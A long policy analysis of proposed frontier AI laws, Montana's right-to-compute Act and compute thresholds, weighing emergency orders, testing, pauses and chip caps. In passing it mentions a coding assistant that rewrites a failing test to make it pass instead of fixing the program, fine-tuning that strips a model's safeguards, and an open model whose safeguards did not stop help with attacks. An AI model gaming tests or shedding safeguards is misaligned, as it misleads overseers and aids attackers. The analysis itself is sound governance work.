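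The bill's emergency power is harder to defend. After a "covered incident", the department may order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, and defying the order can bring fines of up to $20 million a day. Some of these incidents are serious, such as unintended behaviour that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage. But the definition also includes any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. A coding assistant that rewrites a failing test instead of fixing the program might qualify. A shutdown on that ground alone would fail Montana's test, and probably the bill's proportionality requirement.

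The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. An order can begin in either of two ways:

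1. The Secretary normally gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, then issues a provisional order lasting up to 45 days.
2. If the danger is too urgent for notice, the Secretary issues the provisional order at once and explains why in writing.

The developer can request a hearing within ten days. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and prove that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time, and must lift it once the danger has passed. Deliberately violating an order is punishable by up to ten years in prison.

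This is the best-tailored of the strict rules because it applies to one model, for a stated reason and a limited time. A Montana court would probably uphold a similar power, then ask whether each order was demonstrably necessary. That test would be harder for the government to meet than the bill's own standard, under which a federal judge can set aside a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Until a final order replaces it, a provisional order can be challenged in court only on constitutional grounds.

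The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk has to exist now or soon, but the harm can come later. A model that creates a foreseeable and material risk today of a disaster years from now seems to qualify. Under Montana's test, an order based on such a distant harm would be much harder to defend than an order to stop an attack next week.

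### Testing before release

Pre-release testing applies to every model above a threshold, whereas emergency orders stop models that have shown some sign of danger. U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed such testing in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. A developer that released a system without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* contrasts this requirement with the voluntary commitments that governments had mostly relied on.

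The bill requires participation in the tests but sets no passing mark, so it is milder than Amodei's proposal, under which the government could block a model that failed. But the testing programme might turn into something much stricter. The Energy Department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and the options it must develop against superintelligence include "potential nationalization".

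Montana's legal test poses a serious problem for compulsory model testing, which is clearly a restriction and delays developers whose models turn out to be harmless. The state would argue that nobody can tell which models are dangerous without testing them all. The developer would point to the FRONTIER Act and ask why audits, incident reports and emergency orders wouldn't be enough.

A state that has already adopted milder rules would therefore have to show that those rules had failed or predictably would. For a model that copies itself or helps design a pathogen, a single failure might cause the disaster, which is a good argument for testing first. But the state would have to prove to the court both that waiting is unsafe and that the tests can detect the danger. A testing requirement with no power to block a model might survive on that evidence, while a full licensing system would be a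 close case.

### Pauses, bans and limits on chips

Sanders's bill to stop data centre construction is strict in a different way, because it restricts buildings regardless of what their owners plan to train. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) supports the bill by citing a 2023 open letter that called on AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and a later call by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others for a prohibition on superintelligence. Both statements support limits on training certain systems, while a ban on new data centres would also stop a company that only wanted to run existing models. A developer could therefore use them to show that a narrower rule exists, and the bill would probably fail Montana's test.

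The ban and the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House) would fare differently under the right to compute.

The ban covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A court is very unlikely to require a less restrictive way to prevent that, though the state would still have to show how it identified such a system. The ban also covers systems that outperform people across most domains. A developer could fairly argue that outperforming people at law, chess and radiology doesn't make a system dangerous, and the state would have to prove that it does. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which is among the most severe restrictions a law can place on property.

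The pause would depend on the new department's rules, so a slow appointment or a budget dispute would prolong it even if the danger had passed. If the compute threshold is 10^25, as Landes reports, the pause would be broader than any American rule discussed so far, but the one-page summary from Bernie Sanders's Senate office gives no compute figure. Under Montana's test, the pause would probably fail unless the state could show that no advanced training run was safe to continue.

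People who violate or try to evade the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times reported that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill.

A cap on chips restricts ownership itself. In November 2025, the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored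 facility.

Sixteen H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 useful operations a year, so an owner just under the cap would need about five years to reach the forbidden level. The drafters set the limit low because they expect researchers to find ways of training the same model with less compute, and because people could pool small clusters. But the limit also covers universities and small companies that have never tried to build a frontier model. Under Montana's test, a state would have to prove that a 17-chip cluster is dangerous enough to justify inspection, and it would almost certainly lose on current evidence.

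The table sets out the results. The last column is analysis in every row, because no court has ruled.

| Rule | Whom or what it covers | Most it can do | Likely result under Montana's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million annual revenue | Fine a developer that fails to disclose or follow its framework | Pass |
| Outside audits in Illinois SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act | In the FRONTIER Act, above 10^26 operations, with revenue and spending tests | Require access for auditors | Probably pass |
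| EU AI Act | General-purpose models presumed risky above 10^25 operations | Fine a developer or withdraw a model | Duties probably pass; withdrawals depend on the facts |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of development compute and $500 million annual revenue from the system | Shut a system down after an incident | Shutdown mechanism probably passes; some orders fail |
| FRONTIER Act emergency orders | Above 10^26 operations | Suspend one model's training, release or internal use | Power probably passes; orders depend on the facts |
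| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Above 10^26 operations | Bar release without participation in testing | Uncertain |
| Data centre moratorium | New AI data centres | Stop construction | Probably fail |
| Sanders and Casar pause | Advanced AI; reported threshold of 10^25 operations | Stop development, with prison for violations | Probably fail |
| Sanders and Casar ban | Systems that exceed human ability or could disempower humanity | Stop development permanently and destroy the system | Danger-based part may pass; the rest probably fails |
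| MIRI draft treaty | Training above 10^24 operations; clusters above 16 H100s | Forbid training and private, unmonitored ownership | Fail |

### When a safety report is compelled speech

The mildest rules in the table face a legal risk unrelated to Montana's law. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, so a developer could challenge a duty to publish safety reports as compelled speech.

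Courts usually let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no recovery, no legal fees" to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. Such a rule only has to be reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Some courts have applied this test to rules with other purposes, such as public health.

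Much of what the frontier laws require is disclosure of facts. A developer reporting under the FRONTIER Act would have to give the model's release date, the languages it supports and any restrictions on its use. But the developer would also have to publish its assessments of catastrophic risk, which are partly matters of opinion.

The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in California and Montana, has been sceptical of laws that require companies to give opinions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it held that part of a California law probably violated the First Amendment. That part required online businesses to report on whether their products might expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce that risk. The court reached this conclusion even though the reports would go to the state rather than the public. A few weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it ruled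 against a law that required social media companies to explain how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

An AI developer could argue that a catastrophic-risk assessment is the same kind of compelled opinion. California could reasonably answer that those laws concerned what people could read online, while SB 53 concerns whether a product might help someone kill large numbers of people. That answer is weaker if a court treats a model's output as speech, because assessing what the model might tell a user would then look like assessing content.

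No developer appears to have brought this challenge against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. The closest case concerns AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data, whether or not their models meet the 10^26 threshold. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law.

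A successful First Amendment challenge would reach further than any right-to-compute law, because the amendment binds Congress as well as the states. It could strike down the FRONTIER Act's public reporting requirements and leave its emergency orders in place. A developer that prefers disclosure to licensing might regret winning, since legislators who can't require reports may turn to stricter rules that don't require speech.

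### Why a state right can't stop Washington

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. In 2009, Montana's legislature declared that firearms made and kept in the state were exempt from federal regulation. Gary Marbut, who had helped write the law, wanted to make a small rifle without a federal licence. In *Montana Shooting Sports Association v. Holder* (2013), the Ninth Circuit held that he needed one, because Congress may regulate local manufacturing that affects a national market.

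The case for federal power over frontier AI is easier to make, since developers sell their models across state and national borders. Montana's right-to-compute Act isn't written to limit that power.

Export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models in 2026. Until the federal government lifted the controls around the start of July, a company in Billings that relied on one of the models could not have used Montana's Act against either the federal government or Anthropic to regain access.

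The FRONTIER Act would give developers more protection from federal restrictions than Montana can. Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders. A developer could ask a court to block any other action based substantially on that ground. The government could still impose some export controls by citing foreign policy or ordinary military concerns, but officials worried about a catastrophe would have to make written findings and accept time limits.

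The same bill would override parts of state frontier laws. Its preemption clause bars states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. It also bars state approval requirements related to catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. The clause still allows laws that protect children or regulate the businesses that use AI, so Montana's duty on infrastructure operators would probably remain in force.

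The clause doesn't clearly cover a flat state ban on large training runs, because such a ban involves no disclosure, audit, incident report or approval. A developer could still argue that the ban obstructs the federal scheme, but the clause displaces milder state rules more clearly. A right-to-compute law would therefore still matter against such a ban, at least if a city or state agency imposed it.

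Treaties also override state law. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court rejected Missouri's claim that a bird treaty with Britain interfered with its authority over wildlife. If the United States ratified something like MIRI's draft treaty and Congress passed a law to carry it out, the law would override Montana's right to own computers. The First Amendment and the Takings Clause would still apply.

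States can refuse to help enforce federal law, however. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress couldn't make local sheriffs run background checks on gun buyers. The federal government likewise couldn't order Montana's officials to count chips. The FRONTIER Act lets state attorneys general choose whether to receive reports and help enforce the law. Federal officials can enforce it without state help when it applies to a handful of very large companies.

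### Where the two kinds of law might meet

No state appears to have both a general right to compute and a frontier safety law. Arizona's narrower protection for home computing wouldn't affect a developer running thousands of chips, even if Arizona later adopted a law like SB 53.

State legislatures and Congress also write nearly all the frontier safety rules, whereas a right-to-compute statute mainly constrains cities, counties and agencies. California has barred its cities from adopting new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

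In Michigan, Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 that would require large AI developers to publish safety protocols and hire auditors, while the Mackinac Center has been urging the state to adopt a right to compute. If Michigan passed both as ordinary statutes, a court would try to reconcile them. It would have a clear reason to strike down the safety law only if the right to compute were constitutional.

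The federal bills are also still proposals. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, and shows that it was referred to two House committees on the day they introduced it. Any federal bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

Florida has sought to bar one developer, OpenAI, from developing new models. Florida has no general right-to-compute law, so OpenAI would have to rely on other defences. In Montana, which has such a law, the outcome would depend partly on who imposed the bar, because the Act's list of government actions doesn't mention court orders. If the state sued under an older law, such as one against fraud, it could argue that it was enforcing a rule about conduct and that the Act lists fraud as a compelling interest.

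That argument would get the state past the first two questions, but probably not the third. If one product has harmed people, a judge can order the company to change or withdraw it and pay damages. Barring all new models would also stop the company from building a safer replacement. The Florida case shows that a government can start from alleged misconduct, as supporters of a right to compute prefer, and still seek a restriction as broad as a pause.

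## Whether the amount of compute tracks the danger

Most American frontier bills apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Europe's rules start at 10^25. If only training runs of that size can produce a dangerous model, a government can leave personal machines alone, and the two sides have little to disagree about. But if a few chips are enough, oversight can't work unless it also covers small machines.

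Reaching them would be intrusive. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists what governments would need in order to stop such work, including limits on sales of consumer hardware such as personal computers. No bill before Congress or a state legislature appears to go that far.

The owner of a home computer can get a dangerous model by training one or by downloading one that somebody else trained. Training gets cheaper over years, whereas a strong model can become downloadable within months. Much of the debate about thresholds has focused on training, which is probably the less urgent problem.

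### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for regulating models by training compute. It starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors shrink in a regular way as its developer uses more compute to train it. Models with smaller errors tend to have more abilities, many of which are useful for both good and harm. A model that is better at finding security flaws, for example, can help people fix them or exploit them. More people also use and rely on a more capable model, so its failures do more damage.

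Other measures, such as a model's abilities or its number of users, would track danger more closely, but a regulator can't get them early enough. Nobody can test a model before it exists or count its users before its release. A developer can estimate training compute before starting, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing any code. Training with more compute also costs more, so a threshold exempts small developers automatically.

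Heim and Koessler want regulators to use the compute threshold to choose which models to examine, and to base the precautions they require of a developer on that examination. They don't claim that compute measures danger. They would allow some precautions to start at the threshold, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. They admit that some models below the threshold could be dangerous, and leave part of that problem to other laws.

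False alarms from a compute threshold are tolerable, since they lead a large company to do some unnecessary testing. Missing a dangerous model is much worse. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that misses are unlikely at the frontier because the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in them first.

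### Hooker's case against thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, thinks the link between compute and danger is too unstable to support a law. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she called thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She plotted two years of results from a public leaderboard and found that a growing number of large models scored below the best model with fewer than 13 billion parameters. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. She attributes the smaller models' gains to better data and training methods.

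These examples compare parameters, but thresholds are set in operations, and training a small model can take many operations if the developer uses a lot of text. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used about 3.5 trillion. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took roughly 7 × 10^23 operations for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Llama has 22 times fewer parameters, but its training took only about five times less compute, which is still a large reduction in seven months.

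Her other objections don't depend on those examples. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, and no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Advocates of international limits haven't agreed on a number either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight treaty proposals. Four set thresholds, and the level above which they would ban training altogether ranges from 10^24 to 10^27, a thousandfold difference.

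Hooker also points out that laws are vague about how to count compute, which invites manipulation. The most important gap is work done on a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler would not count that work, since it usually takes about 1 per cent as much compute as the main run, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of. But they cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as training with 5 to 20 times more compute would. Work that takes so little compute and can have that much effect is a problem for any filter based on compute, whether or not the law counts it.

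Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with one that moves each year to cover a set percentage of new models, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. Heim and Koessler replied that she misjudges what thresholds are for, since the American and European rules of the time mostly used them to trigger reports and tests. Their reply addresses her complaint that compute is a crude measure of risk, but not her complaint about prediction, because a threshold set at the wrong level will miss dangerous models even if it only triggers reports and tests.

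Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger comes from being ahead of everyone's defences, the threshold should rise with the frontier and cover perhaps fifteen models a year. It should fall as training becomes more efficient if the danger is an ability that is harmful whatever else exists, such as designing a pathogen. A fixed threshold does neither, and on current trends between 100 and 300 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, many of them no longer near the frontier.

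Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that compute thresholds reward developers for using less compute, which speeds up the trend that undermines thresholds. This effect is probably small. Renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so developers already have a strong reason to use less compute, and a duty to publish a report adds little. A licence that could delay a product by months might add more.

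### A comparison of compute and ability

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it published a table of these scores alongside estimates of training compute, which allows a rough test of the 2024 arguments. The models selected below fall on both sides of the legal thresholds.

| Model | First released | Estimated training operations | Epoch's confidence in the estimate | Score |
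|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | Confident | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148 |

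A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover GPT-4 and miss Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scores 22 points higher. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover only Grok 4 and miss GPT-5, which scores slightly higher on perhaps an eighth of the compute. Epoch's margins of error are several points wide, so the order of the last four models is uncertain, but the margins are far too small to explain the gap between those models and GPT-4.

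So compute alone is a poor guide to ability across several years, though it is a better one among models released at about the same time. Kimi K2.5 was not at the frontier in January 2026, because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 154 a month earlier. But the table gives no compute figure for GPT-5.2 or for most of the leading closed models released since, so nobody outside the companies can check whether the best models of 2026 also used the most compute. And because the index measures general ability, a model could score well without being much help to an attacker.

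### How quickly training gets cheaper

Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability a developer gets from a given number of operations. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated how fast it improves, using more than 200 test results from models published between 2012 and 2023. The paper found that the compute needed to reach a given level of prediction error halved about every eight months, so efficiency roughly tripled each year. The margin of error on the halving time runs from 5 months, a gain of about 5 times a year, to 14 months, a gain of about 1.8 times a year.

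That estimate covers only the main training run. Epoch AI later used its capabilities index, which also reflects improvements developers make after that run, and concluded that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. The method assumes that ability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Researchers measure the slope within families of similar models, then attribute any gains that compute doesn't explain to better methods. The slope is based on only 12 models from Meta's Llama series, so using different models could change the result considerably.

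A more direct approach is to find the model that reached a given score with the least training compute, and see how that amount falls from year to year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried this on the same index and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but the paper calls the method quite unreliable. Applying it to models from 2023 to 2025 with another index gives a median of about 16. The results for individual score levels range from about 2 to 30,000, however, so some must be accidents, such as when the first model to reach a score used an unusually large amount of compute. Newer models also use more compute on each answer, so part of the apparent saving in training compute has shifted to answering.

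These rates give a rough idea of when one chip could match a large training run. An H100 running for a year performs about an 800th of 10^25 operations, so its year of work would have to become 800 times more effective:

years needed = log(800) ÷ log(yearly gain)

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until one chip-year matches today's 10^25 operations | Years until it matches today's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
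| 3 times | 6.1 | 8.2 |
| 6 times | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 10 times | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 16 times | 2.4 | 3.2 |

Cheaper chips shorten these times for anyone with a fixed budget. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that operations per dollar grow about 1.3 times a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, this multiplies what a fixed budget can achieve by 3.9 each year and shortens a time of 6.1 years to 4.9. The paper concludes that monitoring for a given ability must cover either a growing amount of hardware or a large amount from the start.

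The table makes the strong assumption that efficiency improves equally at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this on the biggest improvement of the past decade, the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, the basis of today's language models. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly weak level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a stronger one. At the scale of large training runs in 2017, the gain was about 77 times. Someone training on a single chip would therefore have gained much less from the switch than a big company did.

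That switch also happened only once. Past averages include it, so extending them assumes that researchers will keep finding improvements of that size. Such improvements may come faster if AI systems take over some of the research. Memory is another obstacle for small machines. Training a model with 100 billion parameters usually takes more than a trillion bytes of memory, and an H100 has 80 billion. An H100 also costs tens of thousands of dollars, so the hobbyist in this example already has unusual equipment. A gaming card with a fifth of the speed would add another year and a half at the lowest rate in the table and about seven months at the highest.

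The table still suggests that a fixed threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 will mostly stop tracking a fixed level of danger within several years, which is soon for a statute. On any of these estimates, home training of a model as strong as today's best is still unlikely in the next couple of years.

### Downloading a model somebody else trained

Open-weight models spread abilities much faster than cheap training does. According to Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. Four months may be too low, because Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months.

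The lag also depends on the test. Open models trail by about 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are secret. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by accident, but can't easily do so for private ones.

Open models' lag in hacking ability matters more for safety than their lag in a general score. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that two new open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put a newer model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind.

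The lag can be short on average but longer on the hardest tasks. The British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. In their preliminary hacking tests, it performed significantly below the newest frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One test used 41 flaws in the Chrome browser and measured how far a model got towards a working attack. Kimi K3 still set a new high for open-weight models, as The Decoder noted, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

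A home computer can run some of these models. Epoch AI calculated that one top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. The largest open models don't fit on the card. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters and takes up more than 500 gigabytes even when compressed, while the RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory. But anyone can rent a server that can run Kimi K2.5 for a few tens of dollars an hour.

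Modifying a downloaded model is also cheap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. For Kimi K2.5, 1 per cent is about 6 × 10^22 operations, or fewer than five chip-years, which costs roughly $80,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Someone could use that compute to train the model to drop its safeguards or specialise in something dangerous.

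Small developers can also save compute through distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. This can produce similar abilities with a much smaller training run, possibly one below a legal threshold. But someone has to train the stronger model first, which takes a much larger run. If that model is closed, its owner can watch for customers collecting answers on a large scale and cut them off.

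Distillation may also transfer some abilities better than others. The Decoder suggests this as a possible explanation for why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. That would make sense if Moonshot trained it on the answers of American models that refuse many requests for attack code, since a copy can only learn from answers the original gives. But this is a guess about how Moonshot trained the model.

These months-long lags change the purpose of a threshold. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about 460 chip-years. That is far too much computing to do at home, and a regulator could in principle have noticed it, but the run was below every threshold in force. A threshold of 10^24 operations would have covered it. A run at that threshold takes about 80 chip-years and costs about $1.4 million, so the lower threshold would cover many more companies but still not affect households.

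Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't give an American state much control over the strongest open models, though, because Chinese companies make most of those in Epoch's table. And once anyone can download a dangerous model, a government could stop people from running it only by controlling home computers in the way Doctorow warned about.

### Compute spent on answers

A developer or user can also improve a finished model's results by using more compute on each question, either to reason longer before answering or to produce many answers and choose the best. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could make a model trained below a compute threshold as capable as models above it. He cited results from the ARC Prize, a set of visual puzzles, in which scores kept rising as compute increased 10,000-fold.

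Not every model benefits much from extra inference compute. Ord notes that a system at the level of GPT-4 might not be able to use most of a 100,000-fold increase well. Developers have to do substantial research before a model can benefit from thinking for longer, although the additional training may need little compute.

This matters for small machines because a single hard question takes relatively little compute. A large model uses about 10^14 operations for an ordinary answer. An H100 could do ten thousand times as many, or 10^18, in about 40 minutes if it ran as efficiently as it does in training, and in several hours if it did not. A patient attacker with one chip could therefore use a good deal of this extra ability. A company with 10,000 chips could work on 10,000 such questions at once, so large data centres keep a big advantage in projects that need many attempts.

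Existing rules ignore all of this. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the laws that use training thresholds and found none that attaches a duty to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a better measure of ability that combines the two:

ability ≈ a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

Here, a and b are weights that researchers would have to estimate. The formula makes scientific sense, but it would be awkward as law because, as Ord points out, such a threshold depends on how somebody is using the model. The same model would be above the line for one user and below it for another. A regulator would have to monitor use, which is much more intrusive than asking a developer how large its training run was. *Beyond Training* keeps training thresholds as an early screen and treats what happens after training as a separate problem.

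### Training in many places

Regulators can notice a large training run partly because the chips usually sit together. In ordinary training, the chips exchange corrections to the model after every step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy for many steps before merging the results, so slower connections are enough. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used this approach to train a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, with machines on three continents. The run took 6 × 10^22 operations by the usual estimate, far below any threshold in force. It was an early demonstration, so later runs may well be larger.

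Spreading a training run across many sites makes it harder to find but doesn't change its legal status, because thresholds count all the operations used to train a model, wherever they happen. A run of 10^25 operations could use 100 sites with 100 H100 chips each for about a month. Each site would draw about 130 kilowatts before cooling, less than many large supermarkets, and no single cloud company could work out the total from its own bills.

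Secret runs of that kind would still need 10,000 expensive chips and the cooperation of people at many sites. Volunteers with gaming cards could replace some of the chips, but home internet connections are slow and home computers join and leave during a run. Distributed training therefore seems more likely to help a determined company or government avoid detection than to let hobbyists train frontier models. A register of chip sales would address that evasion better than a limit on home computers.

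### Who reaches new abilities first

Efficiency helps large users as well as small ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two of its effects. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given ability. In 2017, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000, and by 2021 it cost $5. The performance effect is that everyone, including the companies that spend the most, gets a better model for the same money.

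If a dangerous ability appears only above some level of performance, the biggest spenders normally reach it first, followed by smaller companies and then individuals. By the time the others catch up, the leaders have stronger models. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers can address the most severe risks, at least for a time. They propose using that time to share information and build defences. For instance, a leading developer could use its best model to find and repair software flaws before people with weaker models can exploit them.

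Recent trends fit the part of this argument about large developers. The frontier has kept rising, and Epoch's October figures show that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But Pilz and colleagues at first assume that people can use only the models they train themselves. Later in the paper they drop that assumption and warn that publishing or stealing a model's weights lets others skip the cost of training. The time for preparing defences therefore depends mostly on the open-weight lag, which is closer to half a year than to the several years in the table above. Half a year may be enough to fix a flaw in a browser that updates itself, but it is much too short to replace old control software in power plants and hospitals.

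A head start also helps less where attack is easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a protein-design model that can't find a cure for a toxin designed by a weaker model. If an ability reaches a point where further improvement makes no practical difference, smaller users catch up with the leaders completely.

Some biological models don't fit the pattern. Pilz and colleagues put the training compute of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at only 10^20 operations, which an H100 could do in about three days. AlphaFold has been very useful to medicine, but they warn that similar tools could help someone develop a weapon. President Biden's 2023 order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but that is still a thousand times what AlphaFold used. For such models, controls on laboratories or on orders of synthetic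 DNA look more promising than any threshold a government could enforce without monitoring ordinary computers.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Most of the evidence so far compares compute with general test scores, because those scores are available. A better test would use a fixed set of dangerous tasks, such as building a working attack on a well-defended system, and record the least training compute used for any model that can do them. Testers would have to remove the models' safeguards, include distilled and specialised models, and allow plenty of compute for each answer. They would also need confirmed compute figures from the developers of closed models.

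If, for several years, training a model capable of a dangerous task took at least about a tenth of the compute used in the largest training runs, a threshold that rises with the frontier would be a good filter. If the compute needed fell tenfold every year, any threshold would soon miss dangerous models or cover thousands of harmless ones. The trend may well differ between hacking and biology, which would favour separate rules over a single threshold.

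Researchers could test the head start in a similar way. For each dangerous ability, they would record when a closed model first showed it, when someone could first download a model with it, when a home computer could run that model, and when most potential victims had a working defence. If defences usually came before the download, governments would have little reason to interfere with private machines. If the download usually came first, governments would have to control the release of models, because inspecting home computers afterwards would be intrusive and late.

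## How strong the evidence of harm is, and who must prove it

The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is unclear, so it can settle the outcome when informed people disagree about a danger, as they do about frontier AI. Montana's Act puts the burden on government, while the Sanders and Casar bill would put it on developers.

### Two ways to assign the burden

The United States and the European Union have tried opposite approaches to the burden of proof for chemicals. Under a 1976 American law, the Environmental Protection Agency could ban a substance that posed an unreasonable risk, but it had to choose the least burdensome rule that gave adequate protection. In 1989, after about ten years of work, the agency banned most uses of asbestos, which causes cancer. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), largely because the agency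 had not shown that milder rules would fall short. Europe's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, requires companies to supply safety data on a chemical before they make or import a tonne or more of it a year.

Montana's test closely resembles the one a court used to overturn the asbestos ban, so a court might demand extensive proof even where nobody doubts the danger. Europe's approach would run into a different problem with AI. A chemical company can run a known set of toxicity tests, but a general AI model can do thousands of things, and nobody has a test that rules out all the harmful ones. A law that required firm proof of safety would therefore amount to a ban, because no developer could supply that proof.

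How much proof to demand depends on which mistake is worse. Let F be the cost of restricting a harmless model, M the cost of allowing a dangerous one, and q the probability that the model is dangerous. Restricting it does less harm on average when:

q × M > (1 − q) × F, which means q > F ÷ (F + M)

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one go free, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. By the same reasoning, if allowing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the government should restrict a model when the probability that it is dangerous is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Someone can therefore support a restriction while thinking the danger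 is unlikely.

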